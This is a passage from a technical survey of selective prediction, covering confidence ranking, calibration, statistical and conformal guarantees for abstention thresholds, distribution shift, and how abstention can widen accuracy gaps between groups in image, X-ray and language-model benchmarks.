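Such swaps probably have a small effect, because temperature scaling barely changed the gap when Rabanser and Papernot tried it. They give a weaker reason, arguing that swaps are very rare because the two probabilities are equal only at isolated temperatures. That doesn't quite follow, since in their own example the inputs cross at one temperature and stay swapped at all higher ones.

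Other methods can make the ranking worse. Histogram binning, for example, gives every score within a range the same value, so the system has to choose at random among tied inputs. Rabanser and Papernot advise against binning and against methods that learn separate adjustments for each class, although Rabanser's thesis recommends both for improving the ranking.

### What the experiments found

Rabanser and Papernot varied noise and capacity separately on "two moons", an artificial dataset of points on two interlocking crescents, one for each class. The gap grew as they added noise, which made the crescents overlap, and shrank when they replaced a straight-line classifier with a small neural network. No straight line can separate the crescents, so the simple classifier is least confident about points near its line, including many that anyone looking at a plot could assign to the right crescent.

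To study noise in real photographs, they used CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, human-relabelled versions of two standard image collections. They took the 10%, 25% and 50% of images with the noisiest labels and drew the accuracy curve for each group. The curves were lower for the noisier groups.

This is some evidence that images people disagree about are also harder for the model, though disagreement can come from careless labelling as well as from unclear pictures. But it concerns how well selection works within a set of noisy images. It doesn't show whether a model working through the whole collection would decline the noisy ones first, which a reader needs to know before taking an abstention as a sign of intrinsic difficulty.

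Rabanser and Papernot compared confidence scores on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, using three networks of increasing size. They tested the largest class value, with and without temperature scaling, and two methods that can reorder inputs. *Self-adaptive training* adjusts the labels of doubtful examples during training. An *ensemble* averages the outputs of five networks trained from different random starting points. If three networks give one class a probability of 95% and two give another class 95%, the highest average is only 59%, so the ensemble can have low confidence where each of its members has high confidence.

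Rabanser's thesis gives the full results. Calibration error here is the average difference between stated confidence and observed accuracy. Lower is better for both measures.

| Method | Small network: gap area | Small network: calibration error | ResNet-18: gap area | ResNet-18: calibration error | WideResNet-50: gap area | WideResNet-50: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest class value | 0.086 | 0.142 | 0.033 | 0.052 | 0.031 | 0.066 |
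| With temperature scaling | 0.085 | 0.008 | 0.033 | 0.045 | 0.032 | 0.050 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 | 0.116 | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.028 | 0.046 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.065 | 0.019 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.030 |

The clearest case is the small network, where temperature scaling removed nearly all of the calibration error but left the gap area almost unchanged. The ensemble had slightly worse calibration than the rescaled network, but its gap area was about a quarter smaller.

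Better ranking may not explain all of the improvement. Ensembles and self-adaptive training can also change the answers, and fewer errors tend to mean a smaller gap area. *Towards Better Selective Classification*, from the research institute RBC Borealis, argues that specialized selective methods succeed because their underlying classifiers are better, and that their selection mechanisms contribute little. The results also depend on the summary measure. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub et al., 2024) compared 13 confidence scores by the average risk of undetected failures, and the order of the methods changed substantially on five of six datasets.

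The same problem affects a test on language models. Rabanser and Papernot compared two sizes of Google's Gemma 3, with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, on two multiple-choice tests: ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and MMLU, which covers many academic subjects. The confidence score was the probability of the first answer token. The larger model had a smaller gap area on both tests, which they attribute to its greater capacity. Comparing each figure with the chance level for that model's accuracy gives a different picture:

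| Test and model | Accuracy | Gap area | Gap area if declining at random | Share of the random gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, 4 billion | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.324 | 35% |
| ARC-Challenge, 12 billion | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.257 | 35% |
| MMLU, 4 billion | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.308 | 35% |
| MMLU, 12 billion | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.219 | 37% |

The larger model made fewer mistakes than the smaller one but, relative to chance, was no better at identifying its own errors. These models are small by current standards, so the result may not hold for the strongest ones.

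Rabanser and Papernot also split the MMLU questions by how far people and language models agreed on them. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the gap area was 0.018 on the easiest quarter and 0.316 on the noisiest. Since random abstention never gives more than 0.368, the score did little or no better than chance on the noisiest questions. They attribute this to label noise. But people and models can also disagree because the models are wrong about a clear question, so the split may partly reflect the limits of language models.

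### When conditions change

Rabanser and Papernot tested distribution shift on CIFAR-10C, which contains CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as blur, fog and heavy compression, at five levels of severity. The gap area rose from 0.004 on clean images to 0.106 at the highest severity.

The drop in accuracy on damaged images can't explain the whole rise. If the network was right on about 95% of clean images, which is typical for this kind of network, its gap area was about 8% of the chance level. At the highest severity, the gap area was at least 29% of the chance level, whatever the accuracy. So the ranking also got worse, and the network was confidently wrong on images it should have declined.

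They also tested a shift that nobody had staged. Camelyon17 is a collection of tissue images for cancer detection in which the test images come from a different hospital than the training images. The gap was wider at the new hospital. But the gap area was already 0.081 on images like those in training, about 20 times the figure for clean CIFAR-10 images, so a good deal of the trouble was there before the move. (Guarantees that hold for one hospital's inputs don't automatically transfer to another's either.)

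The way a network is trained can also make it decline the wrong inputs. Rabanser tested differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit what the model reveals about any one training example. In a toy dataset with 1,000 points of one class and a single distant point of the other, every privately trained model misclassified the lone point, and stronger privacy made the models more confident in the error. On CIFAR-10, a network with a mild privacy setting had to reduce its coverage to 29% of inputs to match the accuracy of an ordinary network. With the strongest setting, the network could not match that accuracy however many inputs it declined.

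### Predicting one's own errors

A designer can check for ranking error by training a second model to predict the first model's mistakes. If the second model identifies mistakes that the first model's confidence score misses, that score is leaving out useful information.

*When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) connects this check to calibration. Suppose a model gives a probability p that the label is 1, and its loss is the squared difference between p and the label. The model's own forecast of its loss is p(1 − p), which is the expected loss if p is right. A *loss predictor* is a separate model meant to improve on this forecast, and its *advantage* is how much it reduces the forecast's squared error.

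For a label y, the actual loss minus the model's own forecast of that loss equals (y − p)(1 − 2p). A loss predictor can therefore beat the model's forecast only if it can identify inputs on which the model is miscalibrated, with p systematically too high or too low.

Suppose a model reads scans from two machines in equal numbers and gives every patient an 80% chance of having a disease. The true rate is 95% among patients scanned on the new machine and 65% among those scanned on the old one. The model is perfectly calibrated overall, and its predicted squared-error loss is 0.16 for every patient. The actual average loss is 0.07 for the new machine and 0.25 for the old, so a loss predictor that takes the machine as an input does better. Using the machine also improves selection. At 50% coverage, selecting by the model's constant score gives 80% accuracy, while declining all scans from the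 old machine gives 95%.

*Multicalibration* rules out this kind of failure because it requires a model to be calibrated within many subgroups as well as overall. Gollakota and colleagues consider the subgroups that a family of loss predictors can pick out. They prove that the largest multicalibration error over these subgroups is at least half the best loss predictor's advantage, and at most the square root of the best advantage in a slightly larger family.

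They tested the relationship on two public datasets, one on credit defaults and one on bank marketing, with 13 and 15 subgroups. For models with poor overall calibration, loss predictors had a larger advantage on the subgroups where calibration was worse. For models with good calibration, they had almost none on any subgroup. (Whether confidence misleads more for some groups of people is a separate question, and experiments on classifiers address it.)

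At p = 0.5, miscalibration does not affect the model's estimate of its own loss, because the factor 1 − 2p is zero and the squared loss is 0.25 whatever the label is. A model that gives 50% for every input therefore estimates its loss exactly, even if 90% of the labels are 1.

Rabanser and Papernot apply the result to selective prediction. They argue that if no loss predictor can beat the model's own forecast of its loss, the model's ranking must be nearly ideal, and that any advantage over that forecast implies a ranking error. The first claim is reasonable if the loss predictors are flexible enough, although the proof omits a factor of 1/coverage, which matters when coverage is low. Even then, the ranking is only nearly the best that the inputs allow, so any gap due to label noise remains.

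The second claim is wrong as it stands, because a loss predictor's advantage can come from bad calibration alone. The earlier model, with 99% confidence in its right answers and 98% in its wrong ones, ranks its answers perfectly. A loss predictor would still easily beat the model's own forecasts, because 98% confidence implies a 2% error rate on answers that are always wrong.

In their own test, Rabanser and Papernot trained a small network to predict a classifier's errors from its internal features, and tracked the advantage as the classifier trained. On CIFAR-10, the advantage hardly changed for any method. On CIFAR-100, it grew considerably for the largest class value, with or without temperature scaling, but not for self-adaptive training or ensembles. On a collection of car photographs, it grew for every method except the ensemble. These results fit the comparison of gap areas, but the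 test measures growth since the first round of training, so an advantage that didn't grow was not necessarily zero.

A loss predictor may also have information that the model never received. Gollakota and colleagues describe a network that screens X-rays and a hospital that also holds each patient's medical history. Even if the network is well calibrated on everything visible in the image, the hospital could predict some of its errors using that history. The network may answer with high confidence for those patients because nothing in the X-ray indicates that it should decline.

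## Statistical guarantees: what they promise about answered inputs

A hospital can put a limit on how often a selective predictor errs when it answers, even if the confidence score ranks inputs badly. The usual method is to run the system on unseen labelled examples and work out how high the true error rate could plausibly be. The resulting guarantee applies to the answered inputs as a group. It is much weaker for any one kind of input and does not cover the declined ones.

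### Certifying a threshold

Suppose a designer fixes a threshold before testing the system on 500 labelled scans. The system answers 300 and gets them all right. A system that errs on 1% of the scans it answers would still get 300 right in a row about 5% of the time, and one with a higher error rate would do so less often. So the designer can say with 95% confidence that the selective risk, the true error rate on answered scans, is at most about 1.0%.

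Geifman and El-Yaniv use the exact binomial bound to certify thresholds. The bound b is the error rate at which the observed number of errors or fewer would occur with only a small probability δ. If there are no errors among n answered inputs, b solves (1 − b)ⁿ = δ. If there are three errors in 300 answers, the 95% bound (δ = 0.05) is about 2.6%.

Designers rarely know the right threshold in advance, so they try several and keep the one that answers the most inputs while meeting the target error rate. The more thresholds they try, the more likely it is that one looks good by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv's search halves the range of candidates at each step, so 500 examples need nine steps, and they divide δ equally among the steps. With 300 answers and no errors, dividing δ this way raises the upper bound on the error rate from 1.0% to 1.7%.

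The guarantees in their paper are stronger than this method supports. For the CIFAR-10 network, they asked for an error rate of at most 1% with 99.9% confidence. At the chosen threshold, the network answered 78% of about 5,000 calibration images and made about 31 errors. The paper gives a bound of 0.99%, but the formula gives about 1.5%. The paper's headline result is a 2% error rate on ImageNet at almost 60% coverage, where an answer counts as right if the correct class is among the top five guesses. The same formula gives a bound of about 2.3% for that result. The error rates on fresh images were 0.92% and 1.89%, within the 1% and 2% limits, but the method doesn't support the confidence the paper states for those limits.

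The method's guarantee holds for any confidence score, even one unrelated to difficulty. If a model errs on 0.5% of scans and the target error rate is 2%, the designer could decline 40% of scans at random and still certify the rest. A certificate is therefore not evidence that the declined inputs were harder. The only sign of a poor score is low coverage, which appears only when the target is stricter than the model's overall error rate.

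### Conformal risk control

Conformal methods originally produced sets of answers that contain the right one with a chosen probability. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended them to any bounded loss that never rises as a system becomes more cautious. In *conformal abstention*, the loss is 1 if the system gives a wrong answer and 0 if it answers correctly or declines.

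With n labelled examples and a limit α, the designer picks the lowest threshold at which (wrong answers + 1)/(n + 1) is at most α. With 999 examples and a limit of 5%, this allows up to 49 wrong answers. The designer adds the 1 to count the next input as an error in advance. If the order of the inputs carries no information, the next input is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so the chance of answering it wrongly is at most 50 in 1,000.

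This guarantee differs from the binomial one in two ways. First, it holds only on average. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the average is taken over the calibration data as well as the new input, so an unlucky calibration sample can produce a threshold whose true error rate is above α. In Angelopoulos and colleagues' own test, on outlining polyps, the limit on the share of polyp pixels missed was 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share missed averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If those results followed a bell curve, about 45% of the splits would have exceeded the limit, though part of the spread comes from the limited number of test images. A hospital calibrates once, so it would probably prefer a bound that holds for 95% of calibration samples.

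The other difference is the denominator. Conformal abstention usually limits wrong answers as a share of all inputs, not of answered ones. Li (2026), in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, writes this as R = A × Q, where A is coverage and Q is selective risk. A 5% limit on R allows a selective risk of 25% at 20% coverage, and at 5% coverage every answer could be wrong. A system that always declines meets any limit, as *Pause and Reflect* (2026) also points out. This happened to Li in one training run, when a classifier of network-intrusion alerts met its target without handling a single alert. (It didn't happen again on retraining.)

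*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) instead targets the error rate among answers, called selective risk. This is harder because selective risk can rise as the threshold rises, and the original conformal guarantee can then fail badly. In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, Angelopoulos (2026) recovers a guarantee with some slack, which depends on how many places in the ranking the threshold moves when one calibration example is left out. With a good ranking, the error rate crosses the limit once and moves away, so the threshold stays in place. If the error rate stays near the limit at many thresholds, leaving out a single example can move the threshold far.

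For 1,000 examples, a 5% limit and an average largest shift of five places, the formula gives a slack of about 0.95 percentage points. The printed result adds this slack directly to the selective risk, but under the paper's own definition of the loss, it should first be divided by coverage. At 20% coverage, this increases the slack to about 4.7 points and the effective limit from 5% to nearly 10%.

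None of these guarantees separates wrong answers to hard questions from answers to unanswerable ones, unless the designer gives each its own budget.

### Subgroups and declined inputs

Suppose 15 of the 300 scans that the system answered came from children, and it got all 15 right. The 95% upper bound on its error rate for children is still about 18%, because 15 correct answers are weak evidence. A low bound on the overall error rate doesn't rule out a high rate for children. If 5% of answered scans are children's and all the errors fall on them, an overall error rate of 1% means the system is wrong on one in five of the children's scans it answers.

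In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set a separate threshold for each group. They tested this on school science questions, with a 10% limit on errors. When they changed the mix of easy and hard questions, a single overall threshold broke the limit in up to 47% of trials. They defined difficulty by the model's own confidence, which is rather circular, but the single threshold still failed when they used another model's scores. For Qwen3-4B, separate thresholds never broke the limit in 500 trials with an unchanged mix, but coverage fell from 85% to 48%.

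The single threshold exceeded the limit in 11% of trials even when the mix stayed the same, although the method guarantees at most 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set, but an exact bound already accounts for sample size. More likely causes are that they searched 100 thresholds without correcting for multiple testing, and that error rates measured on the test half are noisy.

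Small groups are hard to certify. Certifying an error rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence takes at least 29 answered inputs without an error. If five groups equally share the 5% chance that the guarantee fails, each needs 44. A system that requires a certificate for every group would have to decline all inputs from a group with fewer examples, however easy those inputs are. Abstentions in such a system can reflect how much data the designer collected about a group. Salem and colleagues instead fall back on the threshold for the broader group.

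The 1.0% bound would be the same whether the model's withheld answers on the 200 declined scans were all right or all wrong. The designer has labels for these scans and could count the errors. If 120 of the withheld answers were wrong, rejection precision would be at least about 54% with 95% confidence. Certificates don't normally include this figure, though anyone who wants to infer something from an abstention needs it more than the bound on the answers.

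### The assumptions, and how each one fails

Calibration inputs and later inputs are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally probable. This fails if the hospital buys a new scanner, or if users rephrase their questions after the system declines. Conformal guarantees don't require independent inputs, but the binomial bound does, and 300 images from 15 patients provide far less information than one image from each of 300 patients.

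A change in coverage is often the earliest sign of trouble, and detecting it requires no labels. If the system answered 60% of calibration scans and now answers 75%, something has changed. But errors can also rise while coverage stays the same, so someone has to check a random sample of recent answers. Thresholds can miss their error target when the data change. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) set thresholds for a 10% error rate on one dataset and used them on another, and the error rate among answers was above 10% in 14 of 16 such transfers.

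These guarantees assume that the labels are correct. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) studied models that turn questions into database queries. The standard benchmark accepts a query if it returns the same result as a reference query on one database, which a wrong query can do by coincidence. Liu and colleagues set a threshold meant to keep wrong answers to at most 10% of all questions. When two experts judged the answers without knowing how the benchmark had scored them, wrong answers made up 20.0% of all questions for one model and 17.2% for another. The error rate among answered questions must have been at least that high.

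Stricter automatic labels didn't solve the problem. When Liu and colleagues labeled answers by comparing results on several databases instead of one, the experts found fault with only about 37% of the answers this test rejected, and with 15% to 18% of those it accepted. Experts can detect such a failure by relabeling a sample blind, but it doesn't show up in the calibration data.

The guarantee assumes that the threshold was not tuned on the data used to certify it. Suppose a designer tries ten confidence scores with independent results, each with a true error rate of 1%, and tests each on 300 answers. There is a 39% chance that at least one score shows no errors, and its upper bound will then be just below the true rate. Trying several prompts or models on the same examples has the same effect. An error rate on fresh data that exceeds the certified bound is a sign of this problem. *A Joint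 Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) guards against it by using one part of the data to train the model and its score, another to fix the candidate thresholds, and a third only once, for the certificate.

The guarantee also assumes that the model stays the same. A new version or a new prompt may produce different answers, or different scores for the same answers. If an outside company hosts the model, the hospital may not hear of the change. It can find out by running the calibration inputs again and comparing the scores. It can also recount the errors with the existing labels, which depend only on the inputs. But if the designer keeps adjusting the system in response to the same examples, those examples gradually become tuning data.

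### Certifying coverage, and when certification is impossible

A system that never answers can meet some guarantees, so one remedy is to certify coverage as well. Li shows that if wrong answers make up at most 5% of all inputs and coverage is at least 50%, selective risk can't exceed 10%. Yu and Liu's procedure certifies selective risk, coverage, and the value of the answers minus the penalty for abstaining, all at once. It returns a failure if no threshold meets the requirements. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the range of coverage it could certify was 22 percentage points wider than with a cruder bound, but the cruder bound did better on ADE20K, another image collection.

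Some error targets cannot be met at any useful coverage. Kotte shows that if a model's error rate μ is above the target α, the system has to decline at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of its inputs. This bound is Rabanser and Papernot's perfect-ranking benchmark solved for coverage, which is at most (1 − μ)/(1 − α) even with an ideal score.

A system that errs on 20% of inputs must decline at least 11% of them to reach a target error rate of 10% on the inputs it answers. If the designer lowers the target to 5%, the minimum rises to 16%, although the inputs are no harder.

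Kotte tried to certify 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target error rate, with targets of 20% or less. The best of three statistical bounds certified 80 combinations, and none of those exceeded its target on the test data. On NQ Open, a set of factual questions, models were wrong about 80% of the time, so a 10% target would have meant declining at least 78% of questions. On a task of extracting fields into a fixed format, they were wrong about 3% of the time and needed no abstentions. The models were open-weight and had at most 72 billion parameters. A stronger model would make fewer errors and so have to decline less, but the formula for the minimum share declined would be the same.

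### When inputs change or users are hostile

A system can also adjust its confidence threshold during use. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) assumes that inputs may come in any order, and may even be chosen to cause errors, and that the system learns only whether users liked its answers. Before each question, the system draws a threshold at random from a list, favouring those that have worked well. If it answered at a confidence of 0.8, every threshold up to 0.8 would have led to the same answer, so the user's rating counts for all of them.

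Lee and colleagues allow a set share of answers to be wrong and prove a limit on the number of errors above that share. Over T questions, this excess grows at most in proportion to the square root of T. If the constant of proportionality were 1, there could be up to 100 extra errors after 10,000 questions and 1,000 after a million. The guarantee therefore applies over a long run and permits bad stretches within it. It also assumes that the users' ratings are correct.

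Kotte proves that if inputs can change arbitrarily and the system receives labels only for the inputs it answers, no method that ever answers can guarantee an error rate below the target at every moment. With labels for declined inputs too, a monitor that abstained whenever it couldn't certify its answers kept the error rate within the target on all 16 transfers between datasets.

Kotte also reports that a standard adaptive method failed on 14 of the 16, but this is weak evidence against the method because the update rule, as printed, lowers the threshold after errors. The system then answers more inputs when it should answer fewer.

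Adaptive thresholds make single abstentions harder to interpret, because the system may answer a question on Monday and decline it on Tuesday as a result of what other users asked in between.

### The Confidence Gate Theorem

The guarantees so far concern one threshold at a time, while Doku's Confidence Gate Theorem, from March 2026, covers the whole curve of selective accuracy across thresholds. Cortes and colleagues' counterexample showed that selective accuracy can fall as a system declines more inputs. This happens only if the newly declined band of inputs was more accurate than the inputs the system still answers, because the earlier accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracies of these two groups. Doku calls such a band an inversion zone, and the theorem's condition is that there are none.

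Rank alignment, a stronger condition, requires that an input with higher confidence never has a lower chance of a correct answer. It is sufficient but not necessary for avoiding inversion zones. Doku mentions only negligible exceptions, but the difference between the two conditions can be large. For example, three equal groups of inputs might have accuracies of 60%, 50% and 100%, in order of rising confidence. Selective accuracy rises from 70% to 75% to 100% as the system declines the first group and then the second, so there is no inversion zone. Yet the system declines the 60% group before the 50% group, so a steady rise in selective accuracy doesn't show that the inputs declined first are the ones the model is most likely to get wrong.

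Doku's evidence on shift comes mainly from the film recommender, where confidence is based on the number of past ratings. The table shows the typical error in the predicted ratings that remain after the least confident cases are declined. The *ensemble* score measures disagreement among five models.

| Share declined | New users, by count | New films, by count | Later ratings, by count | Later ratings, at random | Later ratings, by ensemble |
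|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.057 | 1.068 | 1.027 | 1.027 | 1.024 |
| 10% | 1.027 | 1.063 | 1.021 | 1.026 | 1.008 |
| 25% | 1.012 | 1.062 | 1.035 | 1.028 | 1.001 |

Declining cases with few ratings reduced the error for new users and, very slightly, for new films. For later ratings, it reduced the error at first but then raised it above the error from random abstention. Doku's tally doesn't show this difference because it counts three drops in accuracy for both methods, although the error only fluctuates under random abstention and rises when cases with few ratings are declined.

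Updating the thresholds on recent data didn't help, because a new threshold can't add information that the ratings count lacks. Doku divided the later ratings into four blocks and reset the thresholds for each block using the previous one. Across the four blocks, the error rose at 14 steps, compared with 11 with fixed thresholds.

Other inversions come from a badly built score. On advertising data from the company Criteo, a hand-made score put more buyers in its low-confidence group than in its middle one (9.3% against 6.9%). The score from a model trained on the same features did not have this inversion.

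In 10,000 hospital records, the share of patients assigned to the right care pathway rose from 23% in the lowest confidence band to 94% in the highest. Doku takes this as a sign that the uncertainty came mostly from missing data, since the theory predicts a steady rise in that case. But a good confidence score would produce the same rise whatever caused the uncertainty, and measures of how much data each record held explained only 2.4% of the variation in confidence. The hospital test also didn't involve a change in circumstances. The claim that abstention still works when data are missing, but not when circumstances change, therefore rests largely on one collection of film ratings. Doku acknowledges that the evidence about changed circumstances comes mainly from a single split of that collection.

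## Experiments on classifiers: when confidence misleads for some groups

As a selective predictor declines more inputs, its accuracy can rise overall but fall on one group of inputs. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found this in experiments on photographs, X-rays and text, reported in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. Within such a group, the model is right more often on the inputs it declines than on those it answers, so an abstention can mark an input the model is more likely to get right.

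### Five datasets, each with a misleading cue

Jones and colleagues chose datasets in which the correct label usually appears with an irrelevant attribute. Waterbirds, for example, consists of images of birds cut from photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. Most waterbirds in the training set appear on water and most landbirds on land, so a model can do well by relying on the background. The researchers formed one group for each combination of the correct label and the misleading attribute, but never gave the models the group as an input.

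| Dataset | Task | Misleading attribute | Smallest group in training | Accuracy of the worst group as coverage falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (photos of celebrities) | Blond or not | Gender | Blond men: 1,387 of 162,770 | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | Waterbirds on land: 56 of 4,795 | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device (chest X-rays) | Fluid around the lung or not | Medical device in the picture | Fluid but no device: 5,467 of 112,100 | Mixed |
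| CivilComments (online comments) | Toxic or not | Mention of a Christian identity | Toxic with a mention: 2,446 of 269,038 | Mixed |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | Does the second sentence follow from the first, contradict it, or neither? | Words such as "never" | Follows, with such a word: 1,521 of 206,175 | Rises slowly |

They trained standard image and language networks to minimize the average loss, and tried the two kinds of confidence score that Geifman and El-Yaniv compared. The first is based on the largest class value, and the second on how much the output varied. The two gave similar results, though the second did slightly worse.

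Overall accuracy rose on all five datasets as coverage fell, but accuracy on the worst group, the one with the lowest full-coverage accuracy, did not rise consistently. On CelebA it fell as the system declined more inputs. On Waterbirds, CheXpert-device and CivilComments it rose a little at some coverages and fell at others. On MultiNLI it rose from 65% at full coverage to 75% at half coverage, but the next-worst group's accuracy rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

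Jones and colleagues also compared each system with an imaginary one that gives the same numbers of right and wrong answers at every threshold but spreads them across the groups at random. This *group-agnostic reference* is a modest standard because it doesn't favor the worst group, yet the real systems did substantially worse than it on that group.

### How declining can lower accuracy

The *margin* of an answer is the model's confidence in it, counted as negative when the answer is wrong. On the scale that Jones and colleagues use, a confidence of zero means the model assigns the classes equal probability. A threshold of 1 therefore removes every answer with a margin between −1 and 1, leaving correct answers above 1 and errors below −1.

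In most groups, the model's errors have confidence near zero and its correct answers have much higher confidence, so a threshold removes mainly errors. But if a model relies on a misleading cue, it can be confidently wrong on inputs where the cue points to the wrong answer. Its few correct answers there tend to have low confidence, because the cue counts against them. Raising the threshold then removes the correct answers and keeps the errors.

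In a made-up case, 100 of 1,000 X-rays belong to such a group. The system declines every X-ray on which its confidence is low.

| | Right, low confidence | Right, high confidence | Wrong, low confidence | Wrong, high confidence | Full-coverage accuracy | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other 900 | 110 | 700 | 75 | 15 | 90% | 97.9% |
| The group of 100 | 32 | 8 | 24 | 36 | 40% | 18.2% |
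| All 1,000 | 142 | 708 | 99 | 51 | 85% | 93.3% |

Overall accuracy rises by eight points, but the small group's accuracy falls by more than half. If the system had spread the same right and wrong answers evenly, as the group-agnostic reference does, the small group's accuracy would have risen to 62%.

Rejection precision is similar in the two groups, at 41% for the other 900 and 43% for the small group. But the model is wrong on only 2% of the X-rays it answers among the 900, so an abstention there signals a much higher chance of error. In the small group, it is wrong on 82% of the X-rays it answers, so an abstention signals a lower chance of error. Someone who sees only the overall figures would wrongly conclude that the model is more likely to err on the X-rays it declines in that group than on those it answers.

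Jones and colleagues prove a general result about when this happens, for groups whose margins have a symmetric and *left-log-concave* distribution. Left-log-concave means that the logarithm of the cumulative distribution function is concave up to the mean, as it is for bell curves and for equal mixtures of two bell curves with the same spread. For such a group, accuracy never falls as the threshold rises if full-coverage accuracy is at least 50%, and never rises if full-coverage accuracy is below 50%.

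If a group's margins follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the odds that an answer with confidence m is correct are e^(2μm/σ²). When μ is negative, these odds shrink as confidence grows. For example, with μ = −0.5 and σ = 1, accuracy is 31% when the system answers every input. In a two-class problem, a confidence of 1 on this scale corresponds to a stated probability of 88%, but such answers are right only 27% of the time. A confidence of 2 corresponds to 98%, and those answers are right only 12% of the time. If the system declines everything below 88%, it still answers 38% of the group's inputs, with an accuracy of 18%. Recalibration that preserves the order of the scores can't fix this, because the ranking within the group is backwards.

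CelebA fits this result, since the model classified less than half of the worst group correctly at full coverage. The result does not apply to Waterbirds and CheXpert-device, where the worst groups had accuracies above 50%. Their margins were skewed, however, with a long tail of confident errors, and accuracy rose at first and then fell.

A group with accuracy above 50% can also gain less than it should. Suppose the model errs on 30% of the worst group's inputs and 5% of all others. Another result from Jones and colleagues implies that, for the worst group to match the group-agnostic reference, the system must at first decline that group's inputs at least six times as often as other inputs (the ratio of the error rates). This assumes that the least confident answers are right about half the time in every group. A system that declines equally often from each group will therefore tend to widen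 the gap in accuracy.

### Confident misses on chest X-rays

CheXpert-device is an example of how this could harm patients. Doctors often drain fluid from around a lung through a chest tube, which is visible on the X-ray, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then does well on patients who are already being treated. The clinically important patients are those with fluid but no device, because their condition may be untreated and unnoticed.

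Suppose radiologists read only the X-rays that the system declines. They won't see the X-ray of an untreated patient for whom the system confidently reports "no fluid." Raising the confidence threshold sends them more X-rays, but the missed diagnoses in which the system is most confident still reach them last. The experiment probably exaggerates the problem, because Jones and colleagues selected the training data so that the presence of a device matched the diagnosis in 90% of cases.

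These results are also hard to interpret because membership in the untreated group depends on the diagnosis, which the classifier is meant to predict. When the correct answer is part of a group's definition, accuracy in that group can fall even if the confidence scores are perfect.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 X-rays without a device, 900 show lungs that look clear, though 5% of these patients have fluid anyway. The other 100 show a faint shadow, and 60% of these patients have fluid. A machine that has the exact probabilities, like Chow's, answers "no fluid" for the 900 and "fluid" for the 100, and is right about 60 of the 105 patients who have fluid. If it declines the 100 doubtful X-rays, its overall accuracy on the X-rays it answers rises from 91.5% to 95%. But its accuracy on those with fluid falls from 57% to zero, because the remaining 45 patients with fluid all get a confident,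 wrong "no fluid".

So a falling curve for a group of this type doesn't prove that the model's confidence was faulty. To show that, a researcher would have to compare confidence with accuracy in a group that is recognizable from the input, such as all X-rays without a device. Better training or calibration may help if the scores are faulty, but if they are correct, the designer has to set a higher penalty for a missed diagnosis. In this example, once the penalty for a miss is more than 20 times the penalty for an abstention, the model should stop answering "no fluid" even for lungs that look clear.

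### Later tests

The clearest recent replication is by Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*. They tested two versions of CLIP, one of them from OpenAI, and Google's SigLIP, all of which classify pictures by comparing them with text descriptions. They didn't train the models on Waterbirds, so the skewed training set in the original experiment can't explain the result.

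The confidence score was the top class's lead over the runner-up. Three models and two ways of describing the birds gave six combinations. In five of them, the worst group's error rate was clearly above the group-agnostic reference when the system aimed to answer 80% of images. For OpenAI's model, the worst group's error rate was 28.1%, against a reference of 22.7%. The score changed when Sahoo and colleagues swapped the background behind the same bird, so it partly measured whether the bird and background matched.

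The effect did not appear on NICO++, a collection of photographs of 60 kinds of object in six contexts. No model's error rate in the worst context was clearly above the reference. This may be because the NICO++ groups depend only on the context, which is visible in the picture, while the Waterbirds groups also depend on the correct answer. But the collections differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show whether that is the reason.

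Sahoo and colleagues also tried using the top class's raw score instead of its lead. On Waterbirds, this made abstention much more even across groups. Coverage of the least-answered group was 4 to 6 points below overall coverage, compared with 13 to 22 points when using the lead, though the overall error rate rose by about 2 points. On NICO++, the same change raised the error rate in the worst context by 5 to 7 points. For OpenAI's model, the change was no better than adding random noise to the original score, which also evens out coverage by making abstentions less informative. A score that works well for the groups in one dataset may therefore fail in another.

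Larger models don't necessarily have a smaller accuracy gap between groups. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) compared models that differed only in size. On average, the larger ones were 2.6% more accurate on ImageNet but 4.2% less accurate on the worst group in UrbanCars, a dataset with misleading cues. The study didn't test abstention, but Jones and colleagues expect abstention to do harm when the gap is large for a model that answers every input.

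Studies using different measures suggest that abstaining can improve accuracy but make a classifier less fair across demographic groups. In *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025), declining the most uncertain cases raised accuracy on an income prediction task from 78% to 83% but reduced fairness, measured by error rates and rates of positive decisions across groups. A method that also took fairness into account reached 80%. On data about reoffending, both methods raised accuracy from 62% to 65%, so accounting for fairness doesn't always mean lower accuracy. In the benchmark *FairlyUncertain* (2024), methods that abstain had the lowest error rates, while methods that never abstain did best on five of the six fairness measures.

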